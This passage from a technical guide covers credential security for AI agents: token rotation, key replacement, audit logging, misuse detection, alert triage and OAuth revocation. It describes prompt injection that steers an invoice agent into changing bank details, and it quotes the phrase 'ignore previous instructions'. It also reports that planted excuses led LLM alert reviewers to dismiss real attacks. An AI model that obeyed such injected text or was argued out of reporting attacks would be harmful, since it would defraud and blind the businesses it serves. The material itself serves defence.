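3. When none remain, the agent asks the authority for a new credential.
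4. If someone has revoked the agent's access, the authority refuses.

If the agent has used k of its n operations when the revocation happens, it can carry out at most n − k more, however fast it works. Parakhin simulated an agent that performs 100 operations per tick (a unit of simulated time) and loses its access at the start:

| Method | Operations after revocation |
|---|---|
| The credential expires after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
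| The agent checks its status every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| The authority notifies the agent, which takes 5 ticks | 500 |
| The credential allows 50 uses | 50 |

The agent's speed was constant, so these results follow directly from the formulas (100 × 60 = 6,000) and aren't evidence about real services. A more informative second simulation had ten slower agents in a chain of delegation. There, the use limit did no better than ordinary expiry: it allowed an average of 32 unauthorized operations, compared with 30 under expiry. Use limits seem to help mainly with fast agents.

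Lowering n, the number of uses per credential, from 50 to 10 raises the share of operations that require contacting the authority from 2% to 10%. Parakhin also acknowledges that an attacker can choose the n most harmful operations.

The mail service has to count a token's uses, because a thief who copies the token can ignore a count kept by the agent's own program. If the service runs on twenty machines, they need a shared record. This removes much of the advantage of a JWT, which each machine can otherwise check by itself. The limit also works only if the thief can't renew the credential. An attacker who has taken over the agent's server can keep requesting another 50 uses until somebody revokes the agent's access.

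Sharing a limit among several agents is harder still. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a task that allows one purchase. The main agent delegates it to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one item, and together they buy two. A retry can also exceed the limit, because the first purchase may have gone through even though the reply timed out. The paper's solution is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before it acts. An agent has to check the remaining limit and reserve its part in a single step, or two agents could both reserve the last item.

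The invoice agent could use a simpler version, with a daily limit. If it normally enters about 40 bills a day, the proxy described earlier could stop it at 60 and alert the clerk. An attacker sending 10 requests a second would reach that limit in six seconds. For changes to bank details, a limit of one makes sense. The clerk would approve each change, and the authorization server would then issue a token that works once. Galluzzo and Regenscheid likewise suggest considering single-use tokens for high-risk applications.

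### Refresh token rotation

With refresh token rotation, the authorization server issues a new refresh token at every refresh and stops accepting the old one. It also records which token replaced which, so it can detect when someone uses an old one again. For clients that can't authenticate, the IETF's security guidance requires either rotation or binding the refresh token to a key.

Suppose the invoice agent runs as a script on the clerk's laptop, with no credentials of its own and with 60-minute access tokens. At 09:00 it refreshes and receives refresh token R1. At 09:05 malware copies R1. If the thief uses it before the agent does, this happens:

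1. At 09:10 the thief sends R1. The server accepts it and returns an access token and a new refresh token, R2.
2. At 10:00 the agent's access token expires, and the agent sends R1.
3. The server sees that somebody has already used R1. It can't tell which of the two is the thief, so it refuses the request and revokes R2.
4. The thief can't refresh again, but the access token from 09:10 works until 10:10.
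5. The clerk has to approve the agent again.

If the agent refreshes first, the thief gets nothing:

1. At 10:00 the agent sends R1 and receives R2.
2. At 10:30 the thief sends R1. The server refuses and revokes R2.
3. At 11:00 the agent sends R2, and the server refuses that too.
4. The clerk has to approve the agent again.

The agent loses its access in both cases, even though the theft failed in the second. Anyone who finds an old refresh token in a backup can therefore interrupt the agent, but they can't read mail with it.

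The IETF's 2025 advice is for the server to revoke only the current refresh token. Hardt and colleagues' OAuth 2.1 draft has the server also revoke the grant behind that token, so the old approval doesn't remain on record.

With rotation, the server reacts without waiting six hours for a person, which changes the earlier calculation. In the worst case, the thief copies the refresh token just after the agent has refreshed, and refreshes for the last time just before the agent does so again. The thief then has access for two access token lifetimes, which is two hours with 60-minute tokens and ten minutes with 5-minute tokens. Short access tokens are much more useful with rotation because the agent refreshes more often and exposes the theft sooner.

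### Missed thefts and false alarms

Those ten minutes depend on the agent refreshing on time. If the agent runs only once a month, or somebody has switched it off, the thief can keep refreshing without raising an alarm. Expiry after inactivity doesn't help, because the thief keeps the chain of tokens active. An attacker who controls the laptop can also avoid detection by saving each new refresh token where the agent expects to find it, so that the server receives one unbroken chain of tokens.

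Ordinary faults can cause false alarms. Suppose the company runs three copies of the agent that share a refresh token, R5. When their access token expires, the first copy sends R5 and receives its replacement, R6. A tenth of a second later the second copy also sends R5, the server treats this as theft, and all three copies lose access. A single agent can trigger the same alarm if the reply containing R6 is lost and the agent sends R5 again.

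Some authorization servers allow a grace period, during which they still accept the old refresh token. In *Implementation questions around refresh token rotation*, a 2020 discussion on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, Aaron Parecki pointed out that attacks within that period would be hard to detect. David Waite replied that a grace period only hides the race between two requests, and that the client may still keep the wrong token and fail later. Waite preferred to turn rotation off for such a client, possibly until its developers fix it.

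The usual fix is a lock, which a copy takes before it refreshes the token. The copy then checks whether another copy has already refreshed, refreshes if necessary, saves the new token and releases the lock. A log from May 2026 in *Cursor does not refresh OAuth access tokens for MCP Servers*, a thread on the coding tool's forum, shows such a lock held for less than a fifth of a second. But WorkOS warns that this kind of lock often expires after a set time. If a copy pauses for longer than that, a second copy takes the lock and both refresh. It is more reliable to have one component do all the refreshing, or to give each copy its own refresh token.

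In the mailing-list discussion *First Draft of OAuth 2.1*, Dominick Baier named two benefits of rotating refresh tokens. An old refresh token that turns up in a log or source file is less likely to work, and the server can revoke all active tokens when someone uses a refresh token twice. Baier accepted that rotation also causes more false alarms.

Rotation is worth the trouble for the script on the laptop if key binding isn't available. The company's server-based agent needs rotation less, because a copied refresh token is useless without the agent's workload credential. An attacker who can use the agent's key on the server can probably also evade reuse detection. Rotation is still worth having if the agent relies on a static secret stored next to its refresh token.

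### Replacing a client secret

"Rotation" also refers to replacing longer-lived credentials, such as a client secret, which an agent without a workload credential uses to authenticate. If the company cancels the old secret before the agent has the new one, the agent stops. The safe order has an overlap during which both work:

1. List every program that uses the secret.
2. Create a second secret at the authorization server and leave the first one active.
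3. Put the new secret in the vault, and have each program load it.
4. Check that each program can get an access token with the new secret.
5. Watch the authorization server's log until nothing uses the old secret. For the invoice agent this takes at least a week, because its check for duplicate bills runs weekly.
6. Disable the old secret, and delete it a few days later if nothing has failed.

Disabling the old secret before deleting it makes it easy to restore if step 1 missed a program that uses it. Some services allow only one secret at a time, so an agent that uses them has to stop briefly during the change.

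### Replacing a signing key

The authorization server's signing key needs more care, because every resource server checks tokens against it. Suppose access tokens last 60 minutes and the resource servers download the public keys once a day:

1. Generate a new key pair, and publish the new public key next to the old one.
2. Wait a day, so that every resource server has both.
3. Start signing tokens with the new private key.
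4. Wait until the last token with an old signature has expired, which takes 60 minutes plus a few for clock differences.
5. Remove the old public key from the published list.
6. Destroy the old private key, including its backups.

If the server skipped step 2, resource servers would reject the first new tokens because they couldn't verify the signatures. Each token's header contains a key identifier, which the resource server uses to select the right key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid also advise automating the change, and suggest watching for tokens with a retired key's identifier as a possible sign of misuse.

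They recommend these maximum periods for signing with one key:

| Who runs the authorization server | Maximum period |
|---|---|
| A cloud provider that uses the same keys for several customers | 30 days |
| A cloud provider with separate keys for each customer | 3 months |
| The organization itself | 1 year |

Shared signing keys get the shortest rotation period because someone who stole one could forge tokens for every customer. Not all software can rotate keys automatically. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compared the NIST draft with the open-source identity server Keycloak in January, when automatic signing-key rotation was still on Keycloak's list of future work.

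### Replacing credentials after a theft

Letting the old and new client secrets both work during a rotation is safe only if nobody has stolen the old one, because a thief could keep using it to get access tokens. After a theft, the company should disable the old secret immediately, even though the agent will stop working until it has the new one.

If the signing key is stolen, the overlap is much more dangerous. The thief can forge a token for any clerk, any agent and any scope, and can choose its expiry time, so short token lifetimes offer no protection. Keeping the old public key for one more hour, to let genuine tokens expire, gives the thief another hour to use forged ones. The company has to publish the new key, remove the old one at the same time, and make every resource server download the list again. Otherwise a server that updates daily could accept forged tokens for another day.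 Genuine tokens signed with the old key also stop working, so every agent needs a new token.

The new credential also has to reach the agent without reaching the attacker. *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (May 2026), by the security monitoring vendor Mitiga, describes how this can fail with Anthropic's coding agent. An attacker who controls the agent's configuration can receive the replacement token as soon as the agent gets it, so rotating again doesn't help while the attacker still has that control.

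Mitiga reported this to Anthropic on 10 April, and Anthropic replied two days later that the issue was out of scope. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code OAuth Tokens Can Be Stolen Through Stealthy MCP Hijacking*, the reason was in effect that the user had already consented to what might happen. Mitiga calls the decision defensible, since the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's machine, but argues that the attack gives unusually lasting access. Both points are reasonable. Whoever is responsible, the machine should be cleaned before it is given a new credential.

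### Whether to rotate on a schedule

Many companies replace secrets on a fixed schedule, such as every 90 days. This mainly limits the damage from thefts that nobody notices. With 90-day rotation, a secret stolen at a random moment works for 45 days on average and at most 90, whereas without rotation it could work for years. Scheduled rotation rarely helps once the company has noticed the theft. If the company takes six hours to react, the chance that a rotation falls within those six hours is 1 in 360.

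Undetected leaks are common. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including payment, cloud and AI providers. The credentials had been publicly visible for an average of 12 months, and some for five years. The researchers warned the owners they could reach. Two weeks later, about half of the credentials had disappeared from the websites, but the owners had revoked only 26%. Removing a key from a page isn't enough, since copies of the page may survive in archives. After almost six months, 660 of the 1,175 credentials that had worked at the start still worked.

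The 12-month average exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the study counted only keys that still worked. Of the 1,037 strings it found that looked like OpenAI keys, for example, only 181 were valid. Demir and colleagues think most of the others were real keys that had already been revoked or replaced. Still, a 90-day schedule would have ended many of these exposures much sooner.

But replacing the key would only have worked if the new one had not leaked the same way. Of the exposures in JavaScript files, 62% were in bundles, which software assembles automatically when a developer publishes a site. If the software copies the key from the site's settings, the next bundle will contain the replacement. Something like this may have happened during the study. The number of exposed credentials on the websites fell from 1,405 to 706 in two weeks but was back up to 1,019 after six months, and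 the researchers suspect accidental re-exposure.

Demir and colleagues measured how long keys stay exposed, but not how soon thieves use them. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) left fake login instructions in cloud storage as bait, and in eight cases intruders followed them exactly to try to get into a server. If a thief uses a stolen credential within a day, rotating credentials every 90 days is far too slow.

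Someone rotating secrets by hand may forget a program in step 1 or e-mail the new secret to a colleague. But regular rotation is useful practice whatever the exact dates, because a company that replaces a secret every few months knows where it is and can replace it quickly after a theft.

On balance, scheduled rotation is worth doing where software can automate it. It is most valuable for signing keys, because a token forged with a stolen key passes every check and may go unnoticed for a long time. The invoice agent's workload credential already changes every hour, so a separate rotation schedule would add nothing. If its accounting system still requires a static API key, replacing the key every 90 days is a sensible precaution, but the company should also replace it whenever it may have leaked or someone with access to it leaves.

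## Detecting token misuse

If nobody notices a token theft, the thief can keep access for as long as the refresh token remains valid. To detect the theft, a company needs records of its agents' activity and a way to identify the few illegitimate requests.

### What to log

Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for audit records in their IETF draft. For one of the invoice agent's bills, the fields might look like this:

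| Required field | Example |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | wimse://company.example/finance/invoice-agent |
| Delegated subject, if any | 48213 (the clerk's account) |
| Resource or tool | https://accounting.company.example |
| Action requested, and the decision | Create a draft bill; allowed |
| Time, and an identifier for the request or transaction | 09:00:20 UTC on 7 December 2026; req-5521 |
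| Posture or risk state that influenced the decision | Normal |
| Any remediation or revocation, and its cause | None |

The draft also requires the records to be durable and tamper-evident. An attacker who has taken over the agent's server can edit any log stored there, so the company should send copies to another system as the agent works.

The minimum leaves out the token's identifier, the sender's network address, the client software and the amount of data returned, all of which detection depends on. A company that logs only the required fields could show that invoice-agent read a message, but not that the request came from an unfamiliar computer.

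Logs should never contain the token itself, as the example of the contractor showed. A JWT's serial number, jti, is safe to record because it identifies the token but gives no access. For other tokens, a service can record a hash, because nobody can recover a long random token from its hash. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* describes a log that stores the SHA-256 hash of the token behind each event, with the token's scopes. The same token always produces the same hash, so if a token turns up in a public code repository, an investigator can hash it and search the log for every event that used it.

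### Joining the records

The authorization server records who received a token but can't track what they did with it. The mail service logs which messages somebody read, though it may have no record of how they got the token. *AI Agent Identity*, from the identity vendor Zitadel, calls joining these two sets of records "the actual work of agent auditing". They can be joined only if both services record the same identifier.

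Microsoft puts a unique identifier in every access token and records it in the sign-in log and in the logs for mail, files, chat and its Graph API. An analyst who copies the value from the sign-in log has to search the UniqueTokenId field in the mail log and the SignInActivityId field in the Graph log. Some summarized entries and background processes lack the identifier. Microsoft says that before the identifier existed, investigators had to combine tables in complicated ways, often with limited accuracy.

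An identifier for a single token isn't enough if the thief has a refresh token, because each refresh produces an access token with a new identifier. Microsoft therefore adds a session identifier that all tokens from one interactive sign-in share. Zitadel's design for its unreleased next version has a delegation identifier on every row for a similar purpose. The token exchange standard doesn't link the old token to the new one, so the authorization server should log both identifiers when it makes the exchange.

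### Finding the misuse in a log

The following invented extract, from the morning of 7 December, joins entries from three systems by token identifier. The company's server is at 203.0.113.10, and the mail service accepts bearer tokens.

| Time | Logged by | Token | Address | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Login service | 7f3a | 203.0.113.10 | Issue token for mail, mail.read | Issued |
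| 09:00:03 | Login service | b81c | 203.0.113.10 | Issue token for accounting, bills.draft | Issued |
| 09:00:09 | Mail | 7f3a | 203.0.113.10 | Read message 5512 | Allowed |
| 09:00:20 | Accounting | b81c | 203.0.113.10 | Create draft bill, supplier 1182, €4,310 | Allowed |
| 09:31:44 | Mail | 7f3a | 198.51.100.77 | Search all messages for "password" | Allowed |
| 09:31:50 to 09:33:20 | Mail | 7f3a | 198.51.100.77 | Read 180 messages | Allowed |
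| 09:34:10 | Accounting | 7f3a | 198.51.100.77 | List suppliers | Refused: wrong audience |
| 09:40:15 | Mail | 7f3a | 203.0.113.10 | Read message 5519 | Allowed |
| 09:40:31 | Accounting | b81c | 203.0.113.10 | Change bank account, supplier 1182 | Refused: scope |

There are two separate incidents. Someone has copied token 7f3a. The login service issued it to the company's server, which was still using it at 09:40, but a second address had also been using it since 09:31. The person at that address searched for passwords, read 180 messages in 90 seconds and tried the token at a service that doesn't accept it.

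The request at 09:40:31 has a different cause. It came from the usual address with the right token for the accounting system, 16 seconds after the agent read message 5519. An investigator should open that message and look for hidden text. The token's narrow scope prevented the change and left a refusal in the log. If the token had permitted changes to suppliers, the entry would read "Allowed" and be much easier to miss.

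If the hidden text had led the agent to enter €9,400 for an invoice of €940, the log would show an ordinary draft bill, and only a comparison with the invoice would reveal the wrong amount.

### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | Copied token | Machine takeover | Steered agent | Vendor breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network or client software | Yes | Only if the attacker uses the tokens elsewhere | No | Only if the thief uses the tokens elsewhere |
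| Use from two places at once | Yes | Only if the attacker uses the tokens elsewhere | No | Only if the thief uses the tokens elsewhere |
| Failed key proof | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless the thief can use the key |
| Reused refresh token | If the thief copied a refresh token | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
| Unfamiliar resource or scope | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Bulk reading | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
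| Departure from the task | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
| Use of a decoy credential | If the decoy was stored with the token | Often | Rarely | If the vendor's store contains one |

Elastic's published rule *Entra ID Service Principal with Unusual Source ASN* flags software accounts that sign in from a network operator they haven't used recently. It runs every hour and rates a match as medium severity. Because it checks sign-ins, it could catch a thief who uses a refresh token or client secret, but not one who only presents a copied access token to the mail service. To detect that use, the company needs the mail service's log.

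**Use from two places at once.** The simplest check flags any token presented more than once. *Got Ya!* (2025) describes a prototype of this check in a test system that issued a new token for every access. The invoice agent uses one token for an hour, so this check would flag nearly every request it makes. A more useful check compares the addresses a token is used from, but it may also flag legitimate use when several copies of an agent share a token.

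A **failed key proof** is a strong signal of misuse if the log shows which check failed. A proof signed with the wrong key suggests somebody has the token without its key. A proof that is a few minutes too old may only mean a clock is wrong or a program resent an old request, and a refusal that asks for a nonce is routine. A service that doesn't check key binding accepts the thief's request and logs no failure.

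An authorization server that rotates refresh tokens detects by itself when one is reused. The IP addresses in its log may then show which request came from a thief, or that both requests came from copies of the agent.

**Unfamiliar resource or scope.** The invoice agent uses two services and a few operations, so almost any other request deserves attention. Refused requests are especially informative because a thief often has to try a token to learn what it permits, and Zitadel suggests looking at them first. An agent that chooses its own tools is harder to judge because it may have a good reason to use a service for the first time.

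The alert threshold for bulk reading must vary with the calendar. If the invoice agent handles about 40 invoices on a normal day and 400 at the end of the month, a threshold based on two ordinary weeks will trigger a false alarm every month-end. A fixed threshold high enough to avoid those false alarms would let a thief copy several hundred messages on any other day without being detected.

**Decoy credentials.** A decoy is a credential that looks real but no program needs. The company could put a fake API key called "accounting-admin" in the agent's configuration file and raise an alarm if anyone tries it. An attacker who has taken over the server and is collecting secrets can't easily tell the fake key from the real ones. The honeybucket experiment showed that thieves do fall for such decoys.

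Decoy credentials should rarely cause false alarms, but a security scanner or a coding agent that tests every key it finds could trigger one. A decoy must give no real access, and it must be where the company expects a thief to look. A contractor who reads only the debugging log would not find a decoy in the configuration file. A vendor could put decoys in its token store. A customer could authorize the vendor's agent for an empty mailbox, switch the agent off there, and treat any later access as suspicious.

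### Why rules made for people fail

Many companies raise an alarm when an employee's account signs in from London and then from Singapore twenty minutes later, or when it is active at three in the morning. An agent may do both legitimately, because it can run unattended at night and a cloud provider can restart it in another region without notice.

Microsoft points out that agents can get tokens without the device, location and multi-factor sign-in signals that companies use to assess human users. Location is an uncertain signal even for people, and Microsoft warns that its "anomalous token" detection, which looks for tokens used in unfamiliar places, has a higher than normal chance of false positives.

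Shared IP addresses can also make a theft look normal. A vendor's agents may serve all 500 customers from the same few addresses, so a thief inside the vendor's platform has the expected address for every customer. In Mitiga's demonstration, the misuse appeared in the log under a real user and an Anthropic IP address. A thief can also rent a machine from the agent's cloud provider, which would probably satisfy a rule that compares only network operators.

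A company that runs its own agent can make the address useful again by sending all the agent's requests through a proxy whose address nothing else uses. The rule can then flag any other address without learning a baseline. It can also check requests against the agent's own schedule instead of working hours. If the invoice agent starts a run every hour on the hour and finishes within ten minutes, a request at 09:31 is odd whatever the time zone.

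### Checking calls against the task

None of this reveals a steered agent, which uses its own token and key from its usual address. A useful check has to compare what the agent does with what it was supposed to be doing.

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tests one way to do this:

1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model receives the user's request and the list of available tools. It writes a plan of which tools the task needs, which values the request already fixes, and what has to happen first.
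2. Ordinary code compares every call the agent makes with the plan. This takes a few millionths of a second.
3. A second model reviews the flagged calls. It sees the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not the documents the agent has read.

Hidden text in an invoice can't add a tool to the plan, because the plan comes first. The agent may still copy hostile text into a call's arguments, which the second model sees.

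Shavit replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. In those runs, an older model had followed the hidden instructions in 45.7% of attacks. The full check would have cut this to 3.3%, but it also flagged 40% of harmless tasks. A lighter version ignored the order of steps and let the agent look up the user's own data freely. It let 4.3% of attacks reach the harmful step and blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks, though it flagged about a quarter of harmless tasks.

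These figures assume that a blocked agent doesn't find another route. They also come from tests on a target that was easy to attack. When Shavit tried a newer model, GPT-5.2, it followed the hidden instructions in none of 20 runs, so there was nothing to block. That is encouraging, but 20 runs of one known attack aren't enough to tell how newer models would do against an attacker who adapts.

For the invoice agent, a plan for "enter today's invoices" would include reading mail and creating draft bills, so the check would flag a change to a bank account. It would not flag a draft bill for €9,400 instead of €940, because the request doesn't specify the amount. In Shavit's plans, 61% of the steps left the arguments unrestricted.

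Other systems look at how calls relate to each other. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes monitors that check the order of events and follow values from one call to the next. Such a monitor could flag a bank account number that came from an e-mail rather than from the supplier's record. It has to observe all the calls involved, which is difficult when they go to different companies.

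### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 calls a day, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the normal ones. One agent is compromised and makes 200 harmful calls, and the detector flags 90% of them.

False alerts: 999,800 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

True alerts: 200 × 0.9 = 180

Share of alerts that are real: 180 ÷ (180 + 1,000) ≈ 15%

About 85% of the alerts are false because normal calls outnumber harmful ones by 5,000 to 1. Checking all 1,180 alerts at five minutes each would take 98 hours, or a full working day for about twelve people.

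Catching more of the attack hardly helps. If the detector flagged all 200 harmful calls, the share of alerts that are real would rise to only 17%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 64%. On a day without an attack, every alert is false, and analysts who have seen a thousand false alerts a day for months may well stop looking closely.

### Grouping alerts by agent

Counting alerts per agent helps find the compromised one, because all the true alerts concern it and the false ones are spread over many agents. Suppose the company has 1,000 agents that each make 1,000 calls a day, and each agent has one false alert a day on average. If these fall at random, about 630 agents have at least one on a given day, and only about four have five or more. The company would see an agent with ten or more about once in 25 years. The compromised agent has 180 alerts, so a rule that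 reports any agent with at least ten in a day would give the analysts only that agent to investigate.

In practice, false alerts often come in clusters. When a developer releases a new version of an agent, it may behave differently all day and produce hundreds of them. If five agents change on the same day as the attack, the analysts get six cases, and only one is a real attack. That is about 17%, hardly better than before, but six cases are manageable.

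Grouping alerts by identity depends on each agent having its own. If fifty agents share one service account, their false alerts accumulate under that account and can push it over the alert limit every day.

A simple count of alerts also misses an attack that needs only one call, such as a steered agent changing the details of one bank account, because it produces at most one alert. Rare and serious events, such as the use of a decoy or a change of bank details, should therefore go straight to a person.

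Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, uses a more refined method than counting. Each signal has a score s between 0 and 1, and its weight falls with the number of times a day, f, that the rule behind it fires:

w = s ÷ (1 + f/10)

Each new signal raises the identity's risk r, which otherwise halves every six hours:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Suppose the invoice agent triggers a "new network" rule, which has a score of 0.8 and fires ten times a day across the company, so w = 0.4. Soon afterwards it triggers a "bulk reading" rule, which has a score of 0.9 and fires five times a day, so w = 0.6. The combined risk is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76, above Canale's alert limit of 0.7, which neither signal would reach alone. A rule that fires 1,000 times a day would have a weight below 0.01 and add almost nothing to the combined risk.

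### How well detectors do in tests

Canale compared such methods in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with about 415,000 events a day and 26 types of attack. Some of the attacks involved non-human identities, such as services and jobs. These are averages over ten runs:

| Method | False alarms a day | Attacks found | Found within 10 false alarms a day | Found among attacks on non-human identities |
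|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% | 38% |
| Baselines for each identity | 317 | 56% | 7% | 38% |
| Combined risk for each identity | 30 | 62% | 49% | 54% |
| Combined risk, shared with linked identities | 688 | 76% | 18% | 58% |

The last column puts no limit on false alarms, so the 58% comes with 688 a day. Combining signals for each identity did nearly as well with 30 false alarms a day. When Canale also suppressed rules that regularly fired on harmless activity, the linked method found 71% of all attacks with no more than ten false alarms a day.

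Every method that kept false alarms within the limit missed bulk reading when the evidence was only in one system's log. Canale then added a baseline for each identity, table and hour of the day, which caught 29 of 39 such cases without raising more false alarms. Baselines without the hour raised alarms about nightly backups. Canale designed this fix after seeing the failures, so it may do less well on new data.

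The linked method's detection rate fell from 97% to 30% on attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. The methods also did poorly on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover 58 days and include a known test intrusion. At up to ten false alarms a day, they produced only one correct alert, which covered 19 of the 169 intrusion events. Those records come from a single source, so there was nothing to combine. The simulation had 35 sources and complete tables of who owned what, and few companies will have logs that good.

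Shavit tested baselines in a setting closer to AI agents, with simulated sessions of 20 to 30 tasks by twelve invented users. The baselines tracked which tools each session used, how much the arguments varied and the time between calls. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detectors flagged these shares of the suspicious calls:

| Detector | Another person takes over the session | Behavior shifts gradually | Hidden text adds calls |
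|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the same session | 12% | 15% | 11% |
| Baseline from the user's earlier sessions | 24% | 13% | 7% |
| Check against the task plan | 5% | 5% | 76% |

A detector that flagged calls at random would score 5%, so the plan check is useless against someone who takes over the session. That person's requests produce a new plan, and the calls match it. The baselines do slightly better there and poorly everywhere else. A 5% false alarm rate would also be far too high in the earlier example, where 1,000,000 calls a day would produce about 50,000 false alerts. Even at the plan check's 76% detection rate, only 0.3% of the alerts would be real.

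Shavit's sessions are artificial, and richer baselines may do better, but many companies lack the data to build them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that detecting gradual change requires baselines that persist across sessions, which current agent frameworks don't maintain. Shavit also had internal logs from real use, but they covered one endpoint and shared client addresses, so they varied too little to test anything.

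*ADR* (2026) describes a company's use of a detector for AI agents. The detector sends suspicious sessions to analysts, who judged 34% to be real problems, most often exposed credentials. Another 17% were real but harmless, mainly activity by the company's own security testers. The remaining 49% were false alarms, many of them from complicated but innocent work on large codebases. Filtering sessions in two stages before a person saw them helped reduce false alarms. These percentages cover only the sessions sent to analysts, so they don't measure how many attacks the detector missed.

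### Letting a language model sort the alerts

Analysts have time to review only so many alerts, so Canale tested whether language models could dismiss the false ones. The models removed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also dismissed so many true alerts that 31% to 44% of the attacks already detected disappeared from the analysts' list.

Attackers can make a model that reviews alerts dismiss more real attacks. Direct orders such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but plausible excuses did, such as a note that the site's engineers had approved an urgent fix. When an attacker could retry up to eight times, the smaller of two models dismissed 56% of the attacks it would otherwise have reported. An attacker who hides text in an invoice can include such an excuse for the model that reviews the alert.

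Limiting what the model can decide is safer. In Canale's final design, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts directly to analysts, and the model can dismiss other alerts only when it reports at least 90% confidence. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, this design detected 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. The model ruled on 25 detected attacks and dismissed none of them, but in three new simulated worlds it dismissed four of 23.

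### What identity providers offer

Several large providers now sell detection for agents. Microsoft documents six detections for agents that use its Entra Agent ID platform:

- access to resources the agent doesn't normally use
- a sudden rise in sign-ins
- failed attempts to reach resources it isn't authorized to use
- a sign-in on behalf of a user whose own account is at risk
- activity that matches known attack patterns
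- an administrator's confirmation that the agent is compromised

The last of Microsoft's six agent detections records a person's decision, so only five are really detections. All six work offline, so they don't assess a sign-in as it happens, and an agent with a five-minute token could finish its work before the alert appears. Microsoft still labels the agent detections a preview.

One Microsoft detection for older kinds of software accounts takes between 2 and 60 days to learn normal sign-in behavior. Microsoft says the properties it watches include the network address, target resource and client software. An agent that existed for only an hour would be gone before the detection had learned its normal behavior, which is another reason to give the identity to the deployment rather than to each run.

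Google Cloud detects threats to agents that run on its own platform. Its alerts include ones for an unusual number of refused requests, suspicious token creation and the export of data from databases, and the *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes them as arriving in near-real time. One alert is triggered when an agent tries to fetch an account token from the machine's metadata server, a local service that supplies cloud credentials. Google Cloud rates this alert as low severity by default, so a company that forwards only serious alerts to its analysts would miss it.

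Neither Microsoft's list nor Google's gives detection or false alarm rates. Okta advertises a "kill-switch" for agents that deviate from their normal behavior, but this is also a vendor's claim rather than a measurement. A customer can get some idea of how well detection works by copying a token from one of its own agents, using it from another network to read a few hundred harmless messages, and recording whether and how soon an alert arrives.

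## How revocation works and how long it takes

Suppose an analyst sees at 09:45 that someone has copied the invoice agent's mail token and is using it to read messages. The token expires at 10:00. To stop the thief sooner, the company has to revoke something, or end its validity early. It can revoke six different things, but revoking any one of them leaves something else working.

| What the company revokes | What stops | What may keep working |
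|---|---|---|
| One access token | Requests with that token, at services that check for revocation | The refresh token, which can fetch another |
| The refresh token | Further refreshes | Access tokens already issued, and on some servers the grant |
| The grant | Every refresh under the clerk's approval | Access tokens that services check by themselves, and any other grant the clerk gave the agent |
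| The client registration | New tokens for this agent, for every clerk | Access tokens already issued |
| The workload credential | The agent's ability to prove its identity, once the current credential expires | Access tokens already issued |
| The clerk's session | The clerk's own login | The grant and all the agent's tokens |

### Why a password reset may not help

Changing a user's password, a common response to a break-in, may not cut off an agent's OAuth access, because the agent never uses the password, even to refresh its access token. An authorization server can revoke a user's grants when the password changes, but a company has to check whether its own server does.

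On 1 September 2026, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) issued an alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing*, about attackers who pose as government officials, journalists or other public figures. They send a link that leads to the genuine permission page of the victim's mail or cloud provider. When the victim signs in and clicks "Allow", the attacker's application gets access to mail and files. The attacker never sees the password, and multi-factor authentication doesn't help because the victim completes it. According to IC3, the access ends only when victims remove the application in their account's security settings, so those who only change their password may wrongly think they have solved the problem.

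If the clerk approved a fake "Invoice Helper" this way, key binding would not help either, because the authorization server issued the tokens to the attacker's application, which has its own key. The clerk has to remove the grant, or an administrator has to block the application for the whole company. Blocking it is better if several employees may have approved it.

### The revocation endpoint

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, also known as RFC 7009, define a standard way for a client to give up a token. For the invoice agent's refresh token, it works like this:

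1. The agent sends a request to the authorization server's revocation endpoint over an encrypted connection. The request contains the token and, optionally, a hint that it is a refresh token. The agent also authenticates.
2. The authorization server checks the agent's credentials and whether it issued the token to this agent. If not, it refuses.
3. The server invalidates the refresh token. If it can revoke access tokens, it should also invalidate those from the same grant. It may end the grant as well.
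4. The server replies with status 200, and the agent must stop using the token.

If the server replies with status 503 instead, the agent has to assume that the token still exists and try again later.

The server returns status 200 when it revokes a token, but also when it doesn't recognize the token, because a client could do nothing useful with an error. An analyst who pastes only half of the token into the request gets the same reply as one who pastes all of it. Refresh token rotation can cause a similar mistake. If the thief has refreshed since the theft, the company holds an old refresh token and the thief holds the current one. Revoking the old one may return 200 and leave the thief's token working, unless the server ends the whole grant. It is worth checking with the authorization server afterwards whether any token under the grant is still active.

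The endpoint is also meant for the client, so neither the clerk nor an administrator can call it without the agent's credentials. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed it for cleanup, such as after a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and note that it is not in general a countermeasure against token theft. A company responding to theft will usually need the authorization server's administration tools. Anyone who uses the endpoint should get its address from a trusted source, because a fake one could collect working tokens.

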